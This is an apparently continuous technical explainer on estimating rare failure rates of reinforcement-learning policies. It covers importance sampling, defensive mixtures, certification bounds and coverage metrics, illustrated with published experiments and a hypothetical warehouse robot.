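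With the best proposal, about half the tests begin from the hard starts, and about 1 in 2,000 tests produces a failure, 50 times as often as in ordinary testing. The number of tests needed falls by a smaller factor, about 25, because the failures do not all have the same weight. To get the standard error down to 10% of the failure rate, a tester needs about 390,000 guided tests or 9.9 million ordinary ones.

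Half the tests go to starts that cause only 1% of the failures, because a failure from one of these starts would have a large weight if the tester seldom drew them. If the tester used f instead of its square root, 99% of the tests would go to the hard starts, and a failure from any other start would have a weight of about 100. The variance would then be exactly the same as with ordinary testing.

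If the initial conditions fully determine the outcome, f is always 0 or 1, so the square root makes no difference. The best proposal then draws only failing conditions, in their ordinary proportions. Every test gives the same weighted result, so the variance is zero, but using this proposal requires already knowing the failure rate.

### Learning from weaker agents

f is unknown, and a reliable policy produces hardly any failures to learn it from. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind instead learned it from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. Their main experiment uses a Humanoid body, similar to the one in the relay tests, which starts in a random standing pose and has to stay upright. It fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. In a second task, an agent drives a racing car around randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall.

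Five agents trained on each task. The Humanoid agents trained for almost 300,000 episodes, after which the median agent failed once in 110,000 episodes. A test of that agent as long as its training would still have about a 7% chance of showing no failures.

The method works as follows:

1. During training, record the start of each episode and whether the agent failed. Also record how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training procedure added to the agent's actions.
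2. Leave out the earliest episodes, in which the agent fails all the time.
3. Train a neural network on the remaining records to predict the probability of failure.
4. Use its predictions for the finished agent to choose the starts to test.

The predictor needs no extra episodes, since the records already exist. An error in its estimate of the finished agent's overall reliability matters little, because multiplying every prediction by the same number leaves the proposal unchanged. But it has to rank the starts roughly correctly, so the weaker agents must fail from the same kinds of start as the finished one.

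Uesato and colleagues first used the predictor to look for a single failure. For Humanoid, they drew 10,000 starting poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. The search took a median of 33 episodes (6 minutes), compared with 110,000 episodes (77 hours) for random testing. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes. In the driving task, the medians were 5 episodes with the predictor and 1,000 with random testing. They also tried repeating the starts that had caused failures in training. This took a median of about 10,000 episodes for Humanoid, but one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those starts and still failed from others.

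To estimate the failure rate, they drew starting states from the usual distribution, kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and ran the agent only from those they kept. A prediction takes almost no compute compared with an episode, so discarding many starting states adds little to the total.

On Humanoid, the estimate took 15,000 episodes to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 for ordinary testing. For driving, it took 750 episodes compared with 11,000. The Humanoid estimate therefore needed 34 times fewer episodes than ordinary testing, whereas the search needed more than 3,000 times fewer. An estimate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes much to the rate, while a search can keep returning to the worst weakness.

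The last experiment compared 50 versions of a Humanoid agent saved at different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the results could not distinguish between those 36. With the predictor, the researchers could select a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would select on average. They could not have just taken the last version, because reliability did not improve steadily during training. This is what one would expect if training episodes contain too few failures to learn from.

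The researchers measured the true failure rates separately, using 20 million ordinary episodes for Humanoid and 5 million for driving. Comparing the estimates with these rates provides the best evidence that the predictor overlooked no major kind of failure. But agreement within a factor of three is a loose standard, since an estimate that missed half of all failures would still meet it. Guided testing also did better under stricter and looser standards. A developer who needs importance sampling because they can't run enough ordinary episodes couldn't check their estimate this way.

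### Failures that build up over many steps

Uesato and colleagues controlled only the start of each episode. To reach failures that need several disturbances in a row, the tester can choose a disturbance x_t at every step, as in adaptive stress testing. The weight of the episode is then a product over all T steps:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(x_t\mid s_t)}{q(x_t\mid s_t)}$$

An episode's importance weight is the product of the ratios between the true and proposal probabilities at each step, so small errors in the proposal compound over long episodes. If the proposal makes every disturbance in a 200-step episode 5% more likely than it really is, the episode's weight is 1/1.05²⁰⁰, or about 1/17,000. A few episodes can therefore end up with nearly all the weight.

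*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the environment as an opponent that learns, step by step, how to make the policy fail. The method was tested in a small grid world with moving lava, where the agent failed in about 4 of 1,000 episodes. It reached a stable estimate after 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for ordinary testing. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) combines several proposal distributions, so that different ones can cover different kinds of failure.

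*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) extended the approach to much rarer failures and episodes of up to 200 steps. The method trains a neural network that takes the current state and outputs a distribution over disturbances, so the same network can push a falling pendulum further in whichever direction it leans. The algorithm repeatedly samples episodes, tends to keep those that are both plausible and close to failure, and retrains the network on them.

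They tested it on four systems: a pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and a system that stops an F-16 from hitting the ground. Each method had ten attempts of 50,000 episodes each. The last three columns show how far, on average, the estimates were from the true rate.

| System | Failures per 100,000 episodes | Steps | Ordinary testing | Cross-entropy method | Delecki and colleagues |
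|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 20 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 100 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision | 2.2 | 40 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 | 6.6 | 200 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The widely used cross-entropy method fits a proposal to the most dangerous samples so far. The version here ignored the current state. Delecki and colleagues' method was the most accurate on every system. Its 6% error on the pendulum may be as small as the experiment could measure, because the "true" rate there comes from 10 million ordinary episodes with about 200 failures and is itself uncertain by about 7%.

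The method needs a miss distance, such as how far the pendulum stayed from the failing angle. Uesato and colleagues had only a record of whether the agent failed, and they argue that this is why the cross-entropy method would not have worked for them. Also, most of the systems in the table were hand-designed controllers, whose failures may be more regular than those of a trained neural network.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian et al., 2026) applies importance sampling to learned robot policies. One policy controls a simulated four-legged robot that walks over bumps and hollows, which the test can place at each step. The paper estimates the policy's failure rate at 3.6 in 10,000 from about 120,000 episodes. Ordinary testing of the same length would have produced around 43 failures, while the tests with importance sampling produced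 at least 681. After further training of the policy, the estimate fell to 1.5 in 10,000.

They also ran 50 trials per policy on a physical robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. The estimated failure rate was 11% for the original policy (95% interval 6% to 17%) and 4% for the improved system (95% interval 1% to 7%). For the original policy, 50 ordinary trials would have given a somewhat wider interval. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common check for uneven weights, and it was only about 12 for these 50 trials. It does not depend on which trials failed, so it can be low even if the estimated failure rate is fairly precise. The low value does mean that a few trials had a large influence on any weighted average.

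The intervals also leave out errors in the learned risk model, which He and colleagues used to choose training scenarios, to decide which of two policies controls the robot, and to choose test scenarios. A kind of failure that the model rates as harmless would therefore be scarce in both the training data and the test.

When only a few tests can be run, fitting the proposal can use up many of them. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) reduces the number needed by using the same tests to learn where failures lie and to build the proposal. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to text generation and estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion.

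### When the estimate is too low

Importance sampling can give estimates that are consistent but badly wrong, as the cross-entropy method's pendulum result shows. The pendulum can fall left or right, but the fitted proposal pushed it in only one direction. The estimates were 54% too low on average, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points across the ten attempts. A tester who didn't know the true rate would probably have trusted such consistent results. Estimates from ordinary testing varied far more, so their unreliability was obvious.

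*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can happen even though the estimator is unbiased. The proof uses a single normally distributed number, which could be how far the warehouse robot's load is from the centre. Suppose the robot tips over if the load is more than 4 standard deviations to the right or 3.5 to the left. The true probability is about 26 in 100,000, mostly from the left. If the tester knows only about the danger on the right and centres the proposal there, 10,000 tests will give an estimate of about 3 in 100,000, less than an eighth of the true rate, with an apparent standard error of 2%. The proposal can still produce a dangerous load on the left, as unbiasedness requires, but does so only about 3 times in 100 trillion tests.

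The same can happen with a predictor that learned from weaker agents. Suppose the policy from the earlier table, which fails about once in 100,000 episodes, controls the warehouse robot. Late in training, it learned a shortcut through the loading dock that earlier versions never took. It uses the shortcut from 1 in 1,000 starts, and 1 in 100 of those episodes ends in an accident. This doubles the failure rate to 2 in 100,000. But no earlier version had an accident after those starts, so the predictor estimates their risk at 1 in 10 billion.

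In 100,000 guided tests, only one or two will use a short-cut start, and there is a 98% chance that none of these ends in an accident. In that case, the tester will see about 50 failures from the hard starts that the predictor identifies, and will report a rate of about 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 14%. In the other 2% of cases, an accident on the short cut has a weight of 63 and raises the estimate to about 30 times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average, but almost all of them are about half the true rate.

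Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor must have covered all the important failures, because the variance would otherwise be very large. That is true of the theoretical variance, but the tester can only calculate the variance of the observed results, which stays small until an undersampled failure occurs. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that with limited samples, the estimate will often be too low if the predictor underestimates the risk of some starts. They expect this to be uncommon, since a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates risk. For Humanoid they also used a network designed to predict higher risk for starts unlike any in its training data. Neither point helps with the short cut if earlier versions of the robot often began from the same places and drove safely round the dock.

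It is hard to know how common such new failures are. A policy trained with a cost limit may be more prone to them than the Humanoid agent, because the limit pushes it away from the states where earlier versions incurred costs and into other states. Uesato and colleagues state that their method is insufficient if the finished agent's failures are nothing like those of earlier versions.

Changing the algorithm does not necessarily help. *Subset simulation*, the main alternative to importance sampling, divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For the robot, these could be coming within a metre of a rack, then within half a metre, then hitting it. The method estimates the probability of each stage given the one before and multiplies these probabilities. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, point out that subset simulation's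 samples can get trapped around one kind of failure, which again makes the estimate inaccurate.

A proposal can also be too narrow around the failures it does cover. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* that common fitting methods tend to shrink the proposal around the failures they have found. If conditions follow a normal distribution and the proposal's tails are too thin, failures further out get such large weights that the variance of the estimate is infinite. They keep it finite by requiring each part of the proposal to have more than half the variance of the original distribution in every direction. They also caution that a finite variance can still be far too large for a test of realistic size.

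### Mixing in ordinary tests

A simple protection is to draw part of the tests from the ordinary distribution. If a share α of the tests follows the predictor's proposal q_s and the rest are ordinary, then

$$q(x)=\alpha\,q_s(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\le\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

No weight can exceed 2 if half the tests are ordinary. Statisticians call this approach a *defensive mixture*, and Lorek and colleagues trace it to work by Tim Hesterberg. The next table compares three ways of allocating 100,000 tests on the robot with the short cut.

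| | Ordinary tests | Guided by the predictor | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests from short-cut starts | 100 | 1.6 | 51 |
| Chance of seeing a short-cut accident | 63% | 1.6% | 40% |
| Failures expected from the hard starts | 1 | 50 | 26 |
| Largest possible weight | 1 | 63 | 2 |

The mixture still produces many failures from the hard starts, and it raises the chance of discovering the short cut from 1.6% to 40%. If a short-cut accident occurs, it has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate from 1 to 3 in 100,000, which is at least close to the true rate. But there is a 60% chance that the tester sees no such accident and still reports half the true rate. The mixture relies on its ordinary tests to find failures that the predictor misses, and 50,000 ordinary episodes are too few to find short-cut accidents reliably.

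Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary and guided tests separately. If ordinary testing finds several failures, the tester uses the estimate from those tests, and otherwise uses the estimate from guided testing. This needs at most twice as many episodes as ordinary testing alone. Even a single failure in ordinary testing still matters, though. If it came from a start that the predictor rated as safe, it is the best available sign that the predictor has missed something.

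A cap on the weights also makes it possible to calculate a guaranteed upper bound. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this to certify sets of starting states. An engineer first works out from a simplified model which starts should be safe, and the tests then check how often the real system, or a detailed simulation of it, fails from those starts. With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is no higher than

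$$\hat\mu+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

where N is the number of tests and V̂ is the variance of the weighted results. The bound holds even if the predictor is poor, as long as the tests are independent and the tester knows p.

In one example, a car has to brake behind another. The simplified model assumed hard braking, but the simulated car braked much more gently, so it crashed from 0.85% of the supposedly safe starting states. These states all lay in a small region at the edge of the set. The predictor learned this region well, and the bound approached the true failure rate much faster than with ordinary testing. For a small drone with 12 state variables, the predicted failure region missed some of the failures. After a million tests, the bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary testing and a true rate of about 1.37%.

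Both failure rates are far higher than the warehouse robot's, and for very rare failures the last term of the formula keeps the bound too high. If half of 10,000 tests are ordinary and no failure occurs, the 95% bound is 17 in 10,000, almost six times the bound that the rule of three gives for 10,000 ordinary tests. It would take more than 2 million tests for this term alone to fall to the robot's accident rate of 8 in a million. The formula could probably be tightened, but no bound that allows for a completely wrong predictor can do much better than ordinary testing, because only the ordinary tests can detect failures that the predictor misses. The large reductions in testing that Uesato and colleagues report depend on the predictor being roughly right.

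Other methods change the proposal or the predictor. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) adds a heavy-tailed component to the proposal and gradually reduces its share. This component keeps producing extreme conditions while the proposal is still being fitted. It helps with dangers further out in the distribution, but less with one like the short cut, which arises under ordinary conditions.

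With a *control variate*, the tester keeps the ordinary distribution and uses the predictor only to reduce noise. The tester averages the predicted risk over millions of starts, which takes little compute, and then adds the average difference between outcome and prediction in the ordinary tests. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any predictor, whereas a learned proposal has to cover the failures well. For the robot, the chance of seeing a short-cut accident would stay at 63%, as in ordinary testing. The known failures would also stay as scarce, so the tester would rely on the predictor's figure for them with few real accidents to check it against.

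## Measuring how much of the state space was tested

The guided tests in the last example missed the accidents on the short cut because only one or two of 100,000 tests went through the loading dock. A tester who had counted the tests in each part of the building would have noticed the gap. A *coverage metric* turns such counts into one number, the share of a defined set of states or conditions that the tests reached. Programmers have long used coverage to see how many lines or branches of their code the tests run. Counting lines or branches doesn't work for a neural network policy, because the network runs the same code in every state. The tester has to decide what else to count.

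### What the percentage counts

Suppose the tester groups similar states into *cells*. Write 𝒯 for the set of cells that the tests ought to reach, and N_c for the number of test episodes that enter cell c. Then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{number of cells } c\in\mathcal{T}\text{ with } N_c\ge m}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

The tester has to choose how to divide the state space into cells, which cells to include in the total 𝒯, and how many visits m a cell needs to count as tested. Most metrics set m to 1.

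These choices can affect the coverage figure more than the tests do. Suppose that 1,000 episodes on dry floors take the warehouse robot through all of the building's 100 zones except the ramp, which gives 99% coverage. If the tester splits each zone into a wet cell and a dry cell, the same episodes give 49.5%. If the tester keeps the original zones but leaves out the ramp because the robot hardly ever goes there, coverage is 100%.

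### Grids, combinations, neurons and behaviour

The most direct way to draw cells is to use a **grid**, in which each state variable is cut into intervals and every combination of intervals is a cell. *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid to compare agents that choose lockdowns and vaccination drives in a simulated epidemic. The state consists of three shares: people with mild infections, people in hospital, and households in severe financial difficulty. Cuts at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% divide each share into five intervals, which gives 125 cells. But the coverage figures in the results are all multiples of 1/45, so the total seems to have been 45 cells. Two agents scored 11.1%, which would mean they visited five of the 45 cells during training. Five cells out of 125 would be 4%.

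Grids grow very quickly with the number of variables. In one of the tasks that Lin and colleagues tested, 47 numbers describe the starting pose of a Humanoid body. Dividing the range of each number into just two intervals would give about 140 trillion cells. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore first projects the states onto a space with fewer dimensions and draws the grid there. The projection may merge states that differ in something important, such as whether the ramp is wet.

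Testers can also count **combinations of environment conditions**. Suppose that floor, load, lighting, layout and number of workers each have four settings. There are 1,024 full combinations but only 160 pairs of settings, and 16 well-chosen tests can cover every pair. If the robot fails whenever the floor is wet and the load is heavy, it will fail in at least one of these tests. If the failure also requires a particular layout, the chance that the tests include it is about one in four, because 16 tests contain at most 16 of the 64 combinations of any three conditions. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes a metric by Shi and colleagues that counts single intervals, pairs and larger combinations of state variables in this way.

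**Neuron coverage** is the share of neurons in the policy's network that at least one test activates. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the measure. A neuron that no test has activated may point to behaviour that no test has triggered. *DeepTest* (2017), which applied the idea to self-driving cars, counts a neuron as active if its output, scaled relative to the rest of its layer, is above 0.2. A higher threshold would lower the coverage even if the tests stayed the same. Coverage also depends heavily on the network. In *DeepXplore*, the same 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated 57.7% of the neurons in one network, 76.4% in another and 83.6% in a third.

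The last approach measures **diversity of behaviour**. *DreamTest* (2026) groups similar records of test episodes into clusters and compares how many clusters each testing method reaches. This count can rank two methods, but it can't show what share of possible behaviours was tested, because the total is unknown. Measuring diversity can also distinguish methods that find the same number of failures. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), two methods found 13 failures each on average, but one method's failures covered more varied behaviour.

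### Comparing visits in testing and deployment

Reinforcement learning theory has its own notion of coverage, which asks whether a set of recorded data contains enough of what a policy will do. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, defines it with the *concentrability coefficient*:

$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here d_π(s,a) is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a, and μ(s,a) is the probability of the same pair in the data. In tasks with a fixed number of steps, the maximum is also taken over the steps. A coefficient of 10 means that some pair is ten times as common under the policy as in the data. Importance sampling uses the same kind of ratio as a weight, and the coefficient is the ratio's largest value.

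A stricter version requires the data to cover every policy the agent could follow. Che's example is the board game Go, where almost every combination of position and move is reachable under some policy. Data spread evenly over all these combinations would satisfy the requirement, but the coefficient would grow with the number of states, and so would the amount of data needed. A tester with one fixed policy needs only the version for that policy.

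For testing, let C be the largest ratio, over all states, between visits in deployment and visits in the test. If costs are never negative and each state costs the same in both, then

$$J_C^{\text{deploy}}=\sum_s v_{\text{deploy}}(s)\,\bar c(s)\;\le\; C\sum_s v_{\text{test}}(s)\,\bar c(s)=C\,J_C^{\text{test}}$$

The warehouse robot's average cost in testing is 0.0504, so it is certain to stay within its limit of 0.1 if no state is more than about twice as common in deployment as in testing. This bound is often far too cautious. If only the ramp becomes ten times as common, C is 10 and the bound on average cost is 0.504, but the actual average rises only to 0.054.

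If deployment includes a state that the test could never produce, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that an infinite coefficient also makes it impossible to improve a policy reliably from recorded data without further assumptions.

The coefficient compares probabilities, though, and does not account for how many episodes the tester has run. When deployment matches the test exactly, C is 1, the best possible value, even with the ramp included. Yet there is a 99% chance that 1,000 test episodes never enter the ramp. A tester who relies on C also has to check how many visits to expect in each state.

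### The chance of something new

The percentage of cells visited during testing does not show how often the robot would enter the cells it missed. A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, and that statisticians also credit to Alan Turing, estimates that frequency from the test episodes alone.

The tester first gives each episode one label, such as the riskiest cell that the robot entered, using a ranking fixed in advance. If φ₁ labels occur exactly once in n episodes, the *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next episode has a new label is

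$$\hat M=\frac{\varphi_1}{n}$$

If 40 labels each appear exactly once in 10,000 episodes, the next episode has about a 0.4% chance of having a label not seen in those episodes. A fleet that completes 10,000 episodes a day would have about 40 such episodes in that time.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain why this works. Take one episode out and check whether its label occurs among the other 9,999. If it doesn't, that episode would have been a surprise to a tester who had seen only the others. Repeating this for every episode gives 40 surprises in 10,000. In symbols, if label j has probability p_j, then

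$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\varphi_1}{n}\right]=\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is the expected probability of an unseen label after n − 1 episodes. The tester can compute the estimate without knowing how many labels exist. Its standard error is roughly √(φ₁ + 2φ₂)/n, where φ₂ is the number of labels seen exactly twice. If φ₂ is 20, the estimate of 0.4% has a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points.

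*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method into software testing from ecology, where biologists use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Böhme tried it on AFL, a popular program that searches for security flaws using automatically generated inputs, over a total of 8.2 months of testing on six programs. The estimates had fairly low bias and improved as testing went on, even though AFL chooses new inputs partly based on earlier ones.

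For a policy, the estimate depends on the following assumptions:

- The episodes are independent of each other.
- The next episode comes from the same conditions as the test. After a guided search, the estimate applies to the next guided test and not to the robot's next working day.
- New labels say nothing about cost. The 0.4% could consist of harmless arrangements of boxes, or it could include the ramp.

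*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no error has occurred so far, the Good–Turing estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes one, since a first error would be something new. For the robot, this holds only if the label includes the outcome, because an accident in a familiar aisle would otherwise get a familiar label. Even then, the bound of 0.4% is weak, because the rule of three already limits the accident rate to 0.03% after 10,000 episodes without an accident. Good–Turing is more useful for judging how much of the robot's ordinary work the test has not covered.

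Rare labels can also be used to estimate how many cells are missing. The *Chao1* formula adds φ₁²/(2φ₂) to the number of labels seen, where φ₁ and φ₂ are the numbers of labels seen once and twice. If a test has seen 300 labels, 40 of them once and 20 twice, the estimated total is 340. The test has then found about 88% of the estimated total, but the labels it found account for about 99.6% of episodes. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Chao1 for language-model agents, where nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take. Bhardwaj points out that more testing can temporarily lower the percentage of estimated labels found. In the example, one more episode with a new label raises the estimated total to 343 and lowers this percentage from 88.2% to 87.7%.

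### Why single steps are not independent samples

Using one label per episode discards most of the data, but counting every step as a separate observation can make the Good–Turing estimate far too low. A robot that records its position ten times a second, for example, usually stays in the same cell for many steps, so hardly any cell is counted exactly once.

Pananjady and colleagues show how large the error can be. In their example, a process stays where it is with probability 1 − p and otherwise jumps to a random state. If p is 0.01 and there are a million states, a run of 10,000 steps will visit about 100 different states, so the true probability of an unseen state is 99.99%. A state occurs exactly once only if the process leaves it immediately, which happens about once in the run. The estimate is therefore about 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%.

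Their remedy, the *windowed Good–Turing estimator*, compares each step only with steps outside a window around it. Ideally, the window is longer than the *mixing time*, the number of steps after which the current state hardly depends on the starting state. The mean squared error then shrinks roughly in proportion to the mixing time divided by the number of steps, however many states there are. For a million steps and a mixing time of 1,000, this guarantees an error of the order of three percentage points, which is too coarse to confirm an unseen probability of 0.4%. The theory also assumes one long process under constant conditions.

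Böhme describes another option for tests that belong to several species at once. The tester records each cell an episode enters, counting it at most once per episode. This keeps the episode as the independent unit and uses more of the data than giving each episode a single label.

### When a high percentage misleads

In the building with 100 zones, all the severe accidents happen on the ramp, the one zone the tests missed. The coverage of 99% is correct, but it counts the ramp the same as any dry aisle. Smaller cells wouldn't help, because most of the added cells would be in dry aisles.

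Suppose the robot does enter the ramp once during testing and gets down safely, which happens in 20% of visits. Coverage then rises to 100%. If a failure happens in 10% of visits to a cell, a tester who visits once has a 90% chance of missing it, and needs 29 visits for a 95% chance of seeing it. The minimum number of visits m should depend on how rare a failure the tester wants to rule out. Bhardwaj acknowledges a similar weakness in the simplest metric for language-model agents, the share of available tools that the tests use, because a tool counts as covered after one trivial call.

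Removing chance from the simulator only partly solves this. Lin and colleagues run every test with the same random seed, so a given start always leads to the same result, but another start in the same cell may lead to a different one. When they mapped the failures of several agents, some failures formed solid blocks of neighbouring starts and others were isolated points. A grid with one test per cell can find a block larger than a cell, but it will usually miss an isolated point.

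The total can also be wrong. Suppose the tester splits each of the 100 zones into ten speed bands, and the robot's speed controls rule out 600 of the 1,000 cells. Testing every reachable cell would score only 40%. The tester can't delete every cell that no test entered, because that would also delete the ramp and coverage would always be 100%. Shi and colleagues, whose metrics the survey describes, take the total from the ranges of values that the agent reached in training. That total includes impossible combinations within those ranges and leaves out everything beyond them. If the robot trained only on dry floors, the total would leave out wet floors.

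It is safer to remove a cell only for a reason independent of the tests, such as the motor's top speed or, where an exact model exists, a proof over whole sets of states.

### Do tests with higher coverage find more failures?

Most of the evidence is against using neuron coverage as a proxy for failures that testers have not found. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of subsets of test data with the number of faults they revealed, and found that significant positive correlations were rare. One metric, which measures how unusual the network's activations are compared with those in training, correlated with faults in only 3 of 30 configurations.

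Larger test sets both activate more neurons and reveal more errors, so a comparison of coverage metrics has to hold size constant. Guo and colleagues report that Yan and colleagues compared equal-sized sets in 2024, varying the proportion of inputs altered to fool the network. Coverage based on unusual activations rose with the proportion of altered inputs, but ordinary neuron coverage did not. This is some evidence for the first metric, although altered inputs may be easier to recognise as unusual than the ordinary situations in which a robot makes a mistake.

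The few results on reinforcement learning agree. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) describes an experiment with two agents on Mountain Car in which high neuron coverage did not coincide with high reward. *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* (2024) looked at failures directly, in an agent that plays Super Mario Bros. Better test selection found more failures without producing high neuron coverage. One likely reason is that the same neurons can be active in both safe and dangerous states, so a test could activate all of them in dry aisles.

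State coverage has somewhat better support. According to Guo and colleagues, Shi and colleagues found that reward fell as test coverage rose, as would be expected if agents struggle in unfamiliar states. But low reward is only an indirect sign of failure. Gaur and colleagues' results show no consistent link between reward and the share of cells visited in training. In one scenario, the two algorithms with the highest average reward had the lowest coverage, 11.1%. In another, two algorithms with almost the same reward covered 15.6% and 51.1% of cells.

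Lin and colleagues compared the methods more directly by measuring how widely each one spreads its tests. They estimated the *entropy* of 10,000 test conditions from the distances between neighbouring tests. Higher entropy means a wider spread, and the values are comparable only within one task. The table shows the entropy for each method and the average number of tests needed to find a first failure. QD is the method that Kang and colleagues call QDFuzz.

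| Method | Humanoid: entropy | Humanoid: tests to first failure | Mountain Car: entropy | Mountain Car: tests to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 14.95 | 525 | 0.09 | 444 |
| Random testing | 14.69 | 1,261 | 0.02 | 2,177 |
| CureFuzz | 11.67 | 1,117 | −0.01 | 1,502 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.39 | 1,268 | −0.57 | 96 |
| G-Model | −52.31 | 4,008 | −9.52 | over 96,000 |
| QD | −80.61 | 1,789 | −1.20 | 656 |

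On Humanoid, the methods with a wider spread mostly found a failure sooner. On Mountain Car, MDPFuzz was the fastest despite a fairly narrow spread, because the reward guided it to the failures. Ranking the six methods by entropy and by speed gives a rank correlation (where 1 means identical rankings) of 0.89 on Humanoid, 0.83 on Lunar Lander, 0.49 on Cart Pole and 0.31 on Mountain Car. With only six methods, even the higher values could be partly due to chance. PRT had the widest spread in all four tasks, but it also used a human's guess about which conditions were hardest, so its speed is not due to spread alone.

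How widely a method spreads its tests also affects which failures it can find. QD found many failures on Cart Pole, but missed a group that began with the cart far to the left and nearly stationary. Lin and colleagues think that more tests would hardly have helped, because the method keeps returning to failures it has already found.

Measuring coverage can also be slow. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024) explains that MDPFuzz normally estimates how likely it is to have seen a similar result before. On Humanoid, this took about 553 seconds per test. Preparing the usual 2,000 starting tests would have taken more than 12 days, so Lin and colleagues switched the estimation off.

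Better tests can lower coverage. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) simulated pedestrians crossing in front of a self-driving car. A test ended and counted as "interesting" as soon as a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. When there were few pedestrians, those with more sophisticated decision-making produced a larger number of interesting tests, but the tests ended earlier and covered fewer situations. A tester who tried only to maximise coverage would have chosen the pedestrians that produced fewer interesting tests.

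### Weighting cells by cost

An obvious improvement is to give dangerous cells more weight. If cell c has weight w_c, then

$$\text{weighted coverage}=\frac{\sum_{c\ \text{tested}}w_c}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{T}}w_c}$$

Suppose we weight each zone by its cost-to-go, which is 40 on the ramp and about 0.05 in each of the other 99 zones. The tested zones then hold 4.95 of the total weight of 44.95, so coverage falls from 99% to 11%, which is a much better warning that the ramp is untested.

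A tester who is looking for rare, severe failures has to weight each cell by the severity of its cost, without multiplying by the probability of incurring it. Multiplying by the probability would make each cell's weight its contribution to the average cost, so the coverage figure would repeat what the average already measures. The ramp would contribute 0.0004 and everything else 0.05, which would put coverage back above 99%.

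The cost-to-go is harder to obtain. The tester can learn that it is 40 only by putting the robot on the ramp, which means testing the ramp. Before that, the tester has to estimate it with a model trained on other states. If the model treats the ramp like any other zone and predicts 0.05, weighted coverage is again 99%. Such an error is quite plausible, since the Amidar agent's value estimates were always too optimistic in unfamiliar states.

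The weights can come from a source other than the policy's own data. An engineer can rate each cell by the worst harm that could physically happen there, given the robot's mass and top speed and whether people work nearby. Alternatively, the engineer can give every untested cell the highest plausible cost until a test shows otherwise. With a maximum of 50, the ramp would bring coverage down to 9%. An untested cupboard would lower coverage just as much, even if it were harmless, so this method produces false alarms. But the tester can start the robot in each flagged cell next, and a few episodes from there can replace the assumed cost with a measured one.

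### Using coverage in a safety argument

A coverage figure measures only how much was tested, so a safety argument also needs the results from each cell. Suppose the robot has entered each of the 99 zones in at least 760 independent episodes and never had a severe accident. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the severe accident rate is below 1% per visit in all 99 zones at once. A single zone would need only 300 episodes, and the extra episodes allow for the chance of an unrepresentative result in any of the 99. The tester must also list the ramp separately as untested, and the argument applies only if the test visits resemble later ones in speed, load and anything else the cells do not record.

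Steier recommends estimating coverage before deployment and holding a policy back if the data cover its behaviour poorly. This is reasonable, because a large gap in relevant conditions is enough reason to wait. High coverage is much weaker evidence for deploying, because coverage has been only loosely related to failures in experiments.

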